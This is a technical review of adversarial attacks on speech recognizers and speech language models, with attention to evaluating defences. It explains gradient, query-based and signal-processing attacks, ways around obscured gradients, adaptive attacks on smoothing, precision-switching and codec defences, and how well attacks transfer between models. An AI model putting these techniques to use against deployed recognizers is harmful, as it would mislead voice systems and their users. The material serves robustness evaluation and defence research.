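The program went through 5,000 recordings. Whenever the current perturbation $v$ did not spoil a recording's transcript, the program computed a small addition that did, added it to $v$ and cut the result back to the limit. On recordings the program had not used, a nine-second perturbation with a relative peak of about −32 dB spoiled 89% of the transcripts. Random noise with the same peak spoiled far fewer.

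An attacker who cannot compute the gradient can estimate it from queries. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, did this for image classifiers with a method that carries over to audio. It shifts every value of the input by a small amount $h$, up or down at random, then shifts everything the opposite way, and compares the two losses:

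$$\hat g=\frac{\mathcal{L}(x+hv)-\mathcal{L}(x-hv)}{2h}\,v,\qquad v_i=\pm1$$

The attack has the same objective and limit as PGD. Each gradient estimate takes two queries and is very rough, because it uses a single number in place of the slopes for thousands of samples. Abdullah and colleagues put the number of queries per adversarial example in the hundreds of thousands. In 2020, such attacks on speech recognizers either worked only on single words or needed the recognizer's probabilities as well as its transcript.

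Signal-processing attacks target feature extraction rather than the neural network, altering a recording in ways that people hardly notice. The attacker usually needs only a wrong transcript, not a particular one, but a listener must still understand the words. One attack in the 2020 table needed about 15 queries, a few seconds and no knowledge of the recognizer. Abdullah and colleagues say that these attacks have guaranteed success on any recording, whereas a gradient search can get stuck. But nobody had yet used a signal-processing attack to produce a chosen transcript from clean-sounding audio.

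### Scoring an attack

Suppose a speaker says "turn off the kitchen lights", the attacker wants "open the garage door", and the recognizer outputs "open the garage floor". Carlini and Wagner would count this as a failure because they require an exact match with the target. The WER against the target is 25%, which looks like a near miss. The WER against the reference transcript is 80%, which would satisfy an untargeted attacker.

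The strictest standard for a recognizer under untargeted attack counts any change in the transcript as a success for the attacker. Carlini and Wagner object that turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" does little for an attacker. Neekhara and colleagues therefore require edits totaling more than half the length of the original output. They compare the output with the recognizer's output before the attack, not with the reference transcript, so their success rate measures change rather than error. Reporting the average WER at a fixed limit avoids choosing a threshold, but a few extremely long outputs can dominate the average.

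Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that targeted attacks are harder to carry out than untargeted ones, and that untargeted attacks are harder to resist. A successful targeted attack is therefore strong evidence that a system is vulnerable, but a failed one does little to show that it is robust, since the transcript may still be wrong in some way the attacker did not ask for.

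Testers who use several attacks should combine the results recording by recording, counting a recording as defeated if any attack defeats it. If one attack defeats recordings 1 to 60 out of 100 and another defeats recordings 41 to 100, 40% of the recordings survive each attack, but none survive both.

Cheng, Xiang and colleagues proposed a measure for a different kind of harm in *Never Stop Speaking* (August 2026). They attacked speech language models that answer spoken questions aloud. Such a model generates its answer in small units called tokens and stops when it generates an end marker. The attack makes that marker improbable, and it succeeds if the answer reaches the maximum length, which they set at 1,024 tokens. If the chance of stopping were the same at every token, an average answer of 200 tokens would mean a 1 in 200 chance of stopping at each one, and the attacker would have to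 lower that to 1 in 1,000 to get an average of 1,000 tokens.

For one of the models, LFM2.5-Audio, the attacks raised the average answer length from 198 to 942 tokens, and 87 of 100 attacks reached the maximum length. The 13 that failed must still have averaged about 390 tokens, roughly double the normal length. Random noise gave an average of 206 tokens and never reached the maximum. The maximum holds the average down, so a higher one might have allowed a much larger increase.

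This attack would hardly change WER, because the text of the answers stayed largely the same and most of the extra output was near-silence. The harm is the extra computation, though Cheng and colleagues found that peak memory rose only from 8.9 to 10.8 gigabytes. Output length is relevant to speech recognizers too, because encoder-decoder models also stop at an end marker, and Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier attack of this kind on speech recognition.

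### Why measured accuracy is an upper bound

Anyone can check a successful attack by measuring whether the perturbation is within the limit and running the recognizer on the altered file to see whether it makes an error. If both checks hold and listeners still hear the original words, the file is proof that an error exists within the limit.

When an attack fails, the tester knows only that this search, with these settings, found nothing. Uesato and colleagues put this into a formula. Let $L$ be the true worst-case error and $\hat L(a)$ the error that an attack $a$ finds. They call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack:

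$$\text{obscurity}(a)=L-\hat L(a)\;\ge\;0$$

The difference can't be negative because $L$ is the maximum over a set that includes every perturbation the attack finds. The WER under attack is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case WER, and the accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy. A recognizer that keeps 70% accuracy under attack has a worst-case accuracy of 70% or less, possibly zero.

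Testing on more recordings reduces sampling error but not this bias. Running a weak attack on ten times as many recordings only gives a more precise estimate of how well that attack works.

A weak attack can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Uesato and colleagues retested published defences for image classifiers, using attacks better suited to them. One defence, which removes perturbations with a denoising network, fell from 75% accuracy in the original kind of test to 0%. Another, PixelDefend, fell from 75% to under 10%. A model trained on adversarial examples stayed at about 47%, which makes that figure more credible but doesn't prove it is the true one.

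The size of the perturbation that an attack needs is likewise only an upper bound on the smallest size that would work. With their first loss function, Carlini and Wagner needed an average peak of −31 dB to produce the target sentence. A better loss function, which stops adjusting for characters that are already right, reduced this to −38 dB, less than half the amplitude, on the same network. Part of the gain may come from an easier task, because the second version works reliably only when the recognizer takes the most likely label in each frame.

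*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) uses the bound to compare attacks, again on images. For each model, it takes the lowest accuracy that any attack reached and measures how far above it each attack's result lies. This shows which attacks are weak but cannot show that the best of them is good enough.

### How a search can fail

A defence can look safer than it is, and the best-known cause is a hidden gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of 100. Changing a sample from 120 to 121 doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and a gradient search stays where it started. But changing a sample from 149 to 151 moves the rounded value from 100 to 200. The search therefore fails even though harmful perturbations may be as common as before.

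Athalye and colleagues distinguish this case, where the gradient is missing or wrong, from two others. If the defence includes a random step, the gradient changes from one run to the next. If it passes the input through a very long chain of computation, the gradient can become too small or too large to use. They examined nine defences with claims of white-box robustness from a leading machine learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

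If a defence rounds the input, the attacker runs it normally to compute the output, but computes the gradient as if the defence had left the input unchanged. The resulting directions are slightly wrong but usually good enough over many steps. If the defence includes random steps, the attacker averages the gradient over several draws. Averaging 16 draws cuts the random error to a quarter of what a single draw gives.

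A search can also stop too early. With the step size that Prescott and colleagues used, a sample needs 80 steps to get from one edge of the permitted range to the other. They ran 100, which is enough, but a tester who stopped after 20 would leave many samples on the wrong side of the range. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the first result overstated how well the recognizer withstands attack.

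Some results are impossible for a perfect search and so reveal a bad one. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- a single large step does more damage than many small ones
- an attack without the gradient beats one with it
- an attack with no size limit fails on some inputs
- random sampling finds errors that the gradient search missed
- a looser limit does not lead to more successes

The universal perturbation is a mild example of the last of these. When Neekhara and colleagues raised its peak limit from 300 to 400, on a scale that runs to about 32,800, success on new recordings fell from 89.1% to 88.2%. Every perturbation that meets the lower limit also meets the higher one, so the best possible success rate at the higher limit is at least 89.1%, not 88.2%.

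Passing all five checks doesn't prove that the search was good. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases of hidden gradients. This is a particular concern for defences that inject random noise. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack. The tester modifies the defence so that it certainly has adversarial examples, then runs the same attack on it. If the attack doesn't find them, its failure against the original defence is very weak evidence that the defence is robust.

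Evaluators therefore ask for adaptive attacks, meaning attacks redesigned for the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues consider tests that use standard attacks with default settings to be of very limited use, because those attacks were tuned against older defences. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, found that MP3 compression weakened their attack on speech language models, but they add that an attacker who allowed for the compression might overcome this defence. Even an adaptive attack is a search that can miss attacks that would work, so it gives only an upper bound on accuracy under attack. Three defences for speech recognition show how much this bound can change.

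### Adding noise and voting

Randomized smoothing adds fresh random noise to a recording before recognition. An attacker's perturbation is then small compared with the noise, so the outputs with and without the perturbation should be similar. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) trained the DeepSpeech2 recognizer further on noisy speech, then ran it on 16 noisy copies of each recording. They combined the transcripts with ROVER, a program that aligns them and picks the most frequent word at each position. Choosing the most common whole transcript would not have worked, because 100 noisy copies typically produced 100 different ones.

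In the version with stronger noise, the noise was usually only 7 to 11 dB weaker than the speech. The table gives the WER on 100 LibriSpeech utterances under PGD, capped at 100%.

| SNR limit of the attack | No defence | Defence, standard attack | Defence, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8% | 14% | 14% |
| 35 dB | 63% | 29% | 34% |
| 30 dB | 89% | 39% | 46% |
| 25 dB | 100% | 54% | 60% |
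| 20 dB | 100% | 66% | 70% |
| 15 dB | 100% | 90% | 92% |

The adaptive attacker knew about the noise and averaged the gradient over 16 draws. This raised the WER by 2 to 7 points, so ignoring the random component would have flattered the defence slightly. Most of the benefit survived. (Another of the paper's tables gives 77% and 100% at the last two limits for what appears to be the same adaptive test, so the exact gaps are uncertain.)

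The paper's abstract describes the defence as robust to all attacks that use inaudible noise. The evidence for this is good for targeted attacks. The Carlini and Wagner method needed an SNR of 27 dB to produce a chosen sentence without the defence and 8 dB with it, which means the perturbation had to have about nine times the amplitude. The claim is too strong for untargeted attacks, because a perturbation at 35 dB, which few listeners would notice, still raised the WER from 14% to 34%.

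Without voting, the same recognizer had a WER of 19% on clean speech and 35% at 35 dB, so voting mainly reduced the errors caused by the defence's own noise. The adaptive attack, as Olivier and Raj describe it, worked on the noisy copies one at a time. An attack that targeted the result of the vote, or ran for more than their 50 steps, might be more effective.

### Varying the numerical precision

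A neural network can run with its numbers stored in 32 bits or in either of two common 16-bit formats, and each format rounds slightly differently. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) found that switching formats hardly affects recognition of ordinary speech but often makes an adversarial example fail. They therefore propose choosing one of the three formats at random for each recording.

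In the first tests, the attacker did not know this. Pizarro and colleagues built 100 targeted adversarial examples for each recognizer in one format and ran them in all three. For a Whisper model trained in the BF16 format, all of them produced the attacker's exact sentence when the formats matched, but 63% and 88% failed to in the other two formats. With a random format, 51% failed.

That is close to the average of the three results, as expected, and it indicates a limit of the method. An attacker who prepares for one format has a one-in-three chance that the recognizer will use it. Over three tries, the chance of at least one match is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%.

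The scoring also makes the defence look better than it is, because Pizarro and colleagues compare the output with the attacker's sentence and not with what the speaker said. For one CTC recognizer, a change of format prevented an exact match in 83% of cases, but the WER against the target was only 26%. At least 74% of the attacker's words were therefore still in the output, which remained a very poor transcript of the speech.

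The paper describes the defence as causing no loss of accuracy on ordinary speech. This holds for most of the models, including Whisper, whose WER changed by at most a few hundredths of a percentage point. But the WER of one older encoder-decoder model rose from 2.9% to 5.8% when it ran in a different format from the one used in training.

Pizarro and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge. The adaptive attack minimizes the average loss over all three formats, and it produced the exact target sentence every time. They had also built a detector that raises an alarm when the three formats give different transcripts. On German speech, the detector's score fell from 0.86–0.94 to 0.47–0.48, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The adaptive attack needed only 1 to 2.4 dB more noise, measured by segmental SNR.

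A combined detector, which also uses the recognizer's uncertainty about each word in each format, did no better at catching adaptive examples. But fooling it took perturbations nearly as strong as the speech, with segmental SNRs between −0.5 and 3.6 dB. Pizarro and colleagues conclude that the combination forces attackers to make their attacks easier to notice. That may be right, but these results give only an upper bound on the noise an attacker needs. Their adaptive attack ran for 1,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for the standard one, so a longer search might well find a quieter perturbation.

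### Passing speech through a neural codec

A neural codec compresses speech by replacing its internal representation with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook. It then encodes the remainder with a second codebook, and so on. Speech comes out coarse with few codebooks, and adding more preserves finer detail, possibly including an attacker's perturbation. Prescott and colleagues used three such codecs as a filter in front of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 and asked how many codebooks give the best protection.

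Codecs seemed to give Whisper moderate protection against PGD that took no account of the codec. With the perturbation limited to 0.001, Whisper's WER under attack was 38.5% without protection, about 19% with the conventional codecs MP3 and Opus, and between 8.9% and 11.1% with a neural codec.

Choosing the nearest codebook entry is a kind of rounding, so it gives an attack no useful gradient. The first adaptive attack used the standard workaround of treating the codec as if it left its input unchanged. With the perturbation limit raised to 0.005, Whisper's WER behind the neural codecs was only 7.0% to 7.1%. The adaptive attack did less damage than the attack made without knowledge of the defence, even though its perturbations could be five times as large. The adaptive tests used 500 of the original 1,000 recordings, which is unlikely to explain the difference. Prescott and colleagues found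 that the loss had barely changed during the search.

Their second adaptive attack copies the structure of the codec more closely. In place of the nearest entry, it uses a weighted average of all entries, with weights that depend on the squared distances $d_j$ and a temperature $\tau$:

$$w_j=\frac{e^{-d_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k/\tau}}$$

If two entries are at squared distances of 1 and 2, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A small change in the audio shifts these weights smoothly, so the attack has a gradient to follow. At a temperature of 0.1, the nearer entry has a weight of 0.99995, which is almost the same as a hard choice. The attack lowers the temperature as it proceeds, and Prescott and colleagues test the final perturbation on the real codec.

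This attack produced much higher WERs with small and moderate numbers of codebooks, and the apparent best setting largely disappeared. An engineer who had chosen the number of codebooks from the first test would have optimized against an attacker who did not know about the codec. An earlier version of the study, *Trade-offs Between Capacity and Robustness in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026), had reported that the codecs' gains persisted under adaptive attacks. The revision shows that an attacker who knows the defence can still fail if the search can't get through it. Prescott and colleagues do not claim that the newer attack is the strongest possible, since they used one temperature schedule for every codec.

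### What a proof would add

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case error, and a certificate, which is a mathematical proof, gives an upper bound. If an attack found a WER of 34% and a certificate guaranteed no more than 50%, the worst-case WER would be between those two figures. A narrow gap would mean that both bounds were close to the true value.

Randomized smoothing can certify the robustness of classifiers that choose from a fixed list of answers. The tester runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the input, counts the answers and calculates how far a perturbation could shift their probabilities. If the leading answer is far enough ahead, no perturbation below a certain size can change it.

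A transcript has no fixed list of answers. The number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length, and when 100 copies give 100 transcripts, none is ahead. Olivier and Raj get round this by turning the problem into a yes-or-no question: is the output within a WER of $k$ of some sentence $s$? Suppose the answer is yes with probability $p>0.5$ under random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Then it remains yes more than half the time for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

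$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(1-p)\big)=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The guarantee is about single noisy runs, not the combined transcript after voting. It also limits the WER against the speaker's words only if $s$ is the reference transcript.

Estimating $p$ with useful confidence takes tens of thousands of runs for each sentence, which was too much computation for Olivier and Raj with a large recognizer. Faster computing would not solve the whole problem, because the certified size is small. For ten seconds of speech (160,000 samples) with noise of $\sigma=0.02$ at an SNR of 10 dB, the L2 norm of the speech is about 25. If $p$ is 0.99, $R$ is about 0.047, so the certificate covers only perturbations at least 55 dB weaker than the speech. Ten thousand runs without a failure would extend the coverage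 to about 52 dB. To cover the 35 dB at which the attack on the smoothed recognizer succeeded, the recognizer would have to fail less than once in $10^{111}$ noisy runs.

The difficulty comes from the length of the recording. Random noise spreads its energy over every sample, so its total norm grows with the square root of the number of samples, but $R$ depends only on the noise in a single sample. Carlini and colleagues note that other methods of proof for neural networks often require a network designed for the purpose, and that checking even modestly sized networks can take too much computation. They add that a certificate applies only to the particular inputs tested.

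## Comparing attack results across recognizers

If an attack succeeds on every recording with one recognizer and on two thirds of them with another, the second recognizer may be more robust, or the first may have had an easier test. A tester has to use the same attack when comparing recognizers and the same recognizer when comparing attacks. Both comparisons also require the same recordings, perturbation limit, search effort, target text and scoring measure.

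The target text matters because a fifteen-word sentence is harder to fit into two seconds of audio than a three-word one. The attacker's effort includes the number of steps or queries, the computing time and any tuning of the attack to a particular recognizer.

Papers often don't report how long an attack takes to generate or how many queries it needs. A 2020 survey by Abdullah and colleagues tabulated 18 attacks on voice systems. It lists a generation time for five of them, a query count for five, and both for only three. The five known times range from seconds to 32 hours, so the unreported times could also differ greatly. Eleven of the 18 attacks had been tested by their inventors on only one system.

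The sources disagree even on how many steps or queries Carlini and Wagner's method, the standard attack in this field, uses. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 steps, the 2020 survey lists 1,000 queries, and *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) gives 4,000 steps. Each step runs the recognizer about once, so these figures should roughly agree.

### Seven recognizers under the same attacks

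The main controlled comparison comes from the 2022 paper in which Olivier and Raj misprinted the SNR formula. They ran the same attacks with the same settings on seven recognizers trained on LibriSpeech. Two were encoder-decoder models, one using LSTMs (recurrent networks that process the frames in order and carry a memory forward) and the other using transformers (which relate each frame to all the others). Two more were the encoders of these models, run alone with a CTC output. The other three were versions of wav2vec 2.0: two smaller "base" models, fine-tuned on 100 and 960 hours of transcribed speech, and a large one fine-tuned on 960 hours.

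PGD ran for 100 steps on the whole clean test set. The Carlini and Wagner attack ran for 5,000 steps, and its target was whichever of three sentences was closest in length to the original. A genetic attack, which needs no gradient, ran for 2,000 steps. It keeps a population of candidate perturbations and repeatedly builds a new one from the most damaging candidates. The Carlini and Wagner attack and the genetic attack took so much computation that Olivier and Raj limited them to 100 utterances.

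| Recognizer | Clean WER | Carlini and Wagner: success | Carlini and Wagner: SNR | WER under genetic attack (20 dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 5.0% | 66% | 14 dB | 25.5% |
| LSTM with CTC | 6.2% | 91% | 23 dB | 24.3% |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.1% | 100% | 37 dB | 21.6% |
| Transformer with CTC | 5.9% | 100% | 40 dB | 20.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 6.3% | 100% | 35 dB | 13.2% |
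| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.5% | 100% | 35 dB | 16.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 2.9% | 100% | 32 dB | 11.1% |

Under the Carlini and Wagner attack, the LSTMs look much more robust than the transformers. The attack always succeeded against the transformer encoder-decoder but failed on a third of the recordings against the LSTM encoder-decoder, even though its perturbations for the LSTM had about 14 times the amplitude on average. Under PGD, however, the transformers withstood the attack better than the LSTMs.

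The genetic attack produced yet another ranking, with the wav2vec 2.0 models at the top. Which of them did best depends on the metric. The large model had the lowest WER under attack, but the model fine-tuned on 100 hours had the smallest WER degradation, at 6.9 points compared with 8.2 for the large model.

The attack results do not give a single ranking of recognizers, partly because PGD searches for any wrong transcript, while the Carlini and Wagner method searches for one particular sentence. A recognizer can be easy to push into errors but hard to push into producing a chosen sentence, as the LSTMs appear to be.

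Another reason is that an attack's search can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. Encoder-decoder models withstood PGD better than encoder-only models, and Olivier and Raj suspect this is because gradients tend to be obscured in deeper networks. The Carlini and Wagner method, whose objective is good at getting around this problem, succeeded against the transformer encoder-decoder, which supports their explanation.

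The two attacks can partly check each other, because a recording that produces the attacker's sentence also has a wrong transcript. Suppose the Carlini and Wagner method succeeds on a recording at 37 dB, while PGD barely changes the transcript even with louder noise, at 35 dB. Then PGD has missed an error that exists within its limit, and its failure is not evidence that the recognizer is robust. Olivier and Raj do not explain the contrast between LSTMs and transformers.

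A fixed limit of five thousand steps may also be plenty for one network and too few for another, so the attack on the LSTM encoder-decoder might have succeeded more often with a longer search. The 14 dB average is hard to interpret too, because Olivier and Raj do not specify whether it includes failed attacks. Sampling error is a smaller concern, since a margin of nine points around 66% can't explain the gap to 100%.

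The ranking of attacks depends just as much on the recognizer. Liao and colleagues tested several attacks on the small Whisper model, including Muting Whisper, which puts a sound before the speech so that the recognizer outputs nothing. Muting Whisper raised the WER from 4.8% to 99.5%, more than any other attack, but left it at about 6% on four versions of the same model trained to withstand attacks. Their own attack, which targets the recognizer's internal representation of speech, raised the WER to 75.4% on the original model and to between 67% and 71% on the four others.

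### The Kenansville discrepancy

The Kenansville attack deletes weak frequency components from a recording, on the theory that recognizers rely on details that people hardly notice. It is named after a recognizer's mistranscription of "no evil" as "Kenansville". *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) reported mistranscription rates of up to 100%, and found no significant difference in how online listeners perceived normal and altered audio.

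Olivier and Raj found a much weaker effect. The attack did not significantly raise the WER of their seven recognizers as long as the SNR stayed above 20 dB, and below that level people could easily hear the alteration. They say the results are hard to compare because the 2019 paper measured distortion differently and used other recordings. The original speech in that paper's released examples is lower quality than LibriSpeech's, so the attack may work best on speech that recognizers already find difficult.

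The scoring may also matter. A mistranscription rate can count a sentence as mistranscribed if any part of its transcript changes. If an attack changes one word in every twenty-word sentence, that rate is 100% but the WER is only 5%. The original attack also checks the output after each attempt and adjusts how much it deletes from that recording, whereas Olivier and Raj set the SNR in advance.

Neither paper refutes the other. Someone could distinguish between these explanations by running the attack on the 2019 recordings at several fixed SNRs and reporting both scores.

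### The argument from failed transfer

Most strong attack results come from white-box attacks, which need full knowledge of the recognizer. In their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues argue that these results matter little for the security of systems in use. Their argument depends on two premises. The first is that commercial recognizers are secret, so an attacker cannot compute their gradients. The second is that adversarial examples do not transfer, meaning that an example built on a surrogate, a recognizer the attacker does have, fails on the secret one.

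Adversarial images often transfer between image classifiers, so the premise that adversarial audio does not transfer between speech recognizers needed evidence, and there was little. For ten of the 18 attacks in the survey, the table records only that the developers had not tested transfer and believed it would fail.

Abdullah and colleagues trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, an open recognizer, on LibriSpeech. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. They used the Carlini and Wagner method to turn 98 recordings that all the copies transcribed correctly into 17,243 adversarial examples, each aimed at one of eleven target sentences, such as "open the door". When an example made for one copy was played to any other copy, the target sentence was never the transcript or even among the ten most likely transcripts.

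Training the copies with the same seed did not change the result. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to graphics processors, whose calculations vary slightly from run to run, so two identical training runs produce different networks. PGD did no better, with no transfers in the survey's total of 239,968 examples. That total leaves out the examples for "open the door"; with them, the rows of the table add up to 304,261.

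The evidence is narrower than these totals suggest, because all the examples came from 98 recordings and one recognizer design. The experiment also counted an attack as successful only if it produced the complete target sentence, so an attacker who would have accepted any wrong transcript might have succeeded often.

Attacks did transfer when the target transcript was very close to the original. Abdullah and colleagues targeted the transcript that the recognizer ranked second most likely, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". The transfer rate was 6.5% for the quieter examples and 40% for the louder ones, which the surrogate transcribed with more confidence. For the third most likely transcript, the rates were 3% and 31%.

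Chen, Zhang and colleagues soon disputed the general conclusion in their survey, *SoK: A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021). They suspected that the earlier examples had been fitted too closely to one surrogate. They hid ten phrases in two-second clips of songs, with an early version of DeepSpeech as the surrogate, and made the clips more resistant to noise. Five of the ten phrases transferred to a commercial Microsoft service. For "turn off the light", 87 of 92 files worked on that service, but none worked on either of two later versions of DeepSpeech.

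This result disproves the claim that gradient attacks on speech never transfer, but the conditions were much easier. The SNRs ranged from about 4 to 12 dB, so the perturbation had between a quarter and two thirds of the music's amplitude. A file counted as a success if the phrase appeared in any of Microsoft's five most likely transcripts. The 92 files were also successive stages of one search on one clip, so "five phrases out of ten" summarizes the result better than "87 files out of 92".

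At that strength, the perturbation may have contained an imitation of the spoken phrase. Chen and colleagues got their best results with clips whose length let the hidden words keep fairly natural timing, which fits this explanation. If listeners could make out the phrase too, a recognizer that transcribed it would hardly be making a mistake.

### Six factors in a small digit recognizer

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tried to find out what prevents transfer. The transfer rate stayed at zero with DeepSpeech whatever they changed, so they built a smaller recognizer for the spoken digits one to nine, with about 250,000 weights compared with millions in DeepSpeech. They trained five identical copies and made 4,050 adversarial examples, each of which the surrogate accepted with more than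 99% confidence. Then they changed one factor at a time, retrained the copies and repeated the attack.

| Change | Examples that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Images of handwritten digits instead of speech | 19% |
| Learned layers instead of hand-designed frequency features | 60% |
| A convolutional layer instead of a recurrent one | 88% |
| One label per recording instead of a character for each frame | 99% |
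| 30 words in the vocabulary instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four digits in each recording instead of one | 4% |

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues conclude that real recognizers will probably remain safe from targeted transfer, because they need large vocabularies and long outputs. But the drop from 42% to 4% may simply reflect the need for all four digits to transfer at once. If each digit transferred independently with a probability of 42%, all four would transfer in 3% of cases. By the same arithmetic, a fifteen-word sentence would transfer about twice in a million attempts. A score that counts only complete sentences therefore approaches zero as sentences get longer, even when many individual words transfer.

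The percentages can't be compared with results at a stated SNR, because this attack had no hard limit on perturbation size. The experiment is more useful as a guide to which designs may be vulnerable. For example, wav2vec 2.0 lacks recurrent layers and hand-designed features, two of the obstacles identified in the experiment.

### Recognizers with shared pretraining

Olivier and Raj also tested adversarial examples made for one recognizer in their comparison on another. For PGD, with an SNR limit of 25 dB, the table below shows the WER against the speaker's words, so a high figure means the attack transferred. For the Carlini and Wagner method, it shows the WER against the attacker's sentence, so a low figure means the attack transferred.

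| Built on | Tested on | PGD | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with CTC | LSTM encoder-decoder | 14% | 96% |
| LSTM with CTC | Transformer encoder-decoder | 34% | 108% |
| LSTM with CTC | LSTM encoder-decoder | 121% | 86% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 80% | 48% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 84% | 61% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 large | 46% | 91% |
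| wav2vec 2.0 large | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 37% | 63% |

The two base models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained encoder. PGD examples built on one raised the other's WER to 80% or more. Targeted examples transferred partly. In one direction, the output contained at least 52% of the attacker's words.

Shared weights alone do not explain this. The two LSTM recognizers share an encoder, yet the targeted attack hardly transferred between them. Examples built on the large wav2vec 2.0 model partly transferred to the base model, even though the two differ in size and initial weights. Targeted examples built on the base model hardly transferred to the large one.

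An attacker may not need a complete recognizer as the surrogate. Olivier and Raj built perturbations on the pretrained base encoder alone, without transcripts, by pushing its representation of the altered audio as far as possible from that of the original. At 30 dB, this raised the WER of the version fine-tuned on 960 hours from 3.5% to 49%. The WERs of the large model, the LSTMs and the transformers rose by less than two points.

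The follow-up, *Watch What You Pretrain For*, put much more effort into transfer. Olivier and colleagues, including the 2020 survey's lead author, Abdullah, combined two self-supervised surrogates, used a third to choose the best perturbation, and ran 10,000 steps for each of 85 recordings, at an average SNR of 30 dB. They then tested the perturbed recordings on twelve other public recognizers.

Six of these recognizers were pretrained on the same audiobook collections as the surrogates, and they reproduced between 50% and 81% of the attacker's text. Two with other or additional pretraining data reproduced 20% and 22%. The four recognizers without self-supervised pretraining reproduced only 6% to 8%.

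These percentages are one minus the WER against the target, so they measure words rather than complete sentences. If each word had an independent 81% chance of transferring, a seven-word sentence would transfer in full only 23% of the time. The 2020 experiment counted complete sentences, so its zero is not directly comparable to this 81%, but the difference in scoring can't explain the whole gap.

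All twelve recognizers were vulnerable to an attacker who only wants to ruin the transcript. The eight with self-supervised pretraining had WERs of at least 100%, and the other four had WERs between 63% and 91%. Few users would accept transcripts from even those four, which Olivier and colleagues describe as partially resistant.

To isolate the effect of pretraining, Olivier and colleagues compared pretrained wav2vec 2.0 models with models of the same design that were not pretrained. They used a simpler attack with 1,000 steps and measured its success by character. They counted only rates above 20% as partial success because unrelated sentences share some characters. The character-level success rate was 25% to 47% for attacks transferred between separately pretrained models fine-tuned on 960 hours. It was 7% to 11% from these models to those without pretraining, and 2% to 4% in the opposite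 direction. Between the two models without pretraining, it was 19% and 23%.

The models without pretraining were also less accurate, with clean WERs of 9% and 11%, which could have distorted the comparison. Olivier and colleagues therefore attacked pretrained models they had fine-tuned on only ten hours or one hour of speech, with clean WERs of 11% and 25%. Examples built on the large models still had success rates of 37% to 43%, which is good evidence that pretraining, rather than accuracy, made the difference. The preprint calls self-supervised learning "the main cause" of transfer, but the 2023 workshop version, *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*, calls it "a major cause". The more cautious wording fits the results better, because pretrained models fine-tuned on very little speech made poor surrogates.

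Olivier and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer between self-supervised models because the models learn many of the same features. A model has to represent nearly everything in the audio to fill in masked parts of it. Speech is so redundant that two models trained only to transcribe it can rely on different details. They have not tested this explanation directly. They also found that attacks with less demanding targets transfer better. Among five small recognizers trained only on LibriSpeech, an attack meant to add the word "But" at the start of the transcript transferred in 18% of cases on average.

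Olivier and colleagues also changed the search by randomly switching off parts of the surrogates at each step, a technique called dropout. In the example they plot, dropout slowed the attack on the surrogate, but the attack did not transfer without it. An evaluator who tunes an attack only for the surrogate may therefore underestimate the risk to other recognizers.

### Feature-level attacks and fine-tuned models

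In 2026, Liao and colleagues built an untargeted attack on the small Whisper model, without using the recognizers they wanted to mislead. It produced a WER of 53% on a large Whisper model. On two self-supervised models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, the WER was 42% and 40%. Most waveform attacks built on the same small model had little effect on wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT.

Liao and colleagues limited the change to 10% of the norm of the speech's internal representation, which does not correspond to a particular SNR. Part of their attack's advantage over the older attacks could therefore come from a looser limit.

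In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) studied a common commercial arrangement, in which an organization fine-tunes a public recognizer and keeps the result private. They fine-tuned four public models on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic speech, then attacked them with perturbations built using only the public originals. The attacks raised the average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%, with the SNR at 27 dB or more. Fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech instead of 30 lowered the WER under attack by only four or five points, to about 82%.

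The *CommanderSong* attack transferred from the open recognizer Kaldi to a service from the Chinese company iFlytek. In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues suspected that iFlytek had fine-tuned Kaldi's public model, which could explain the transfer.

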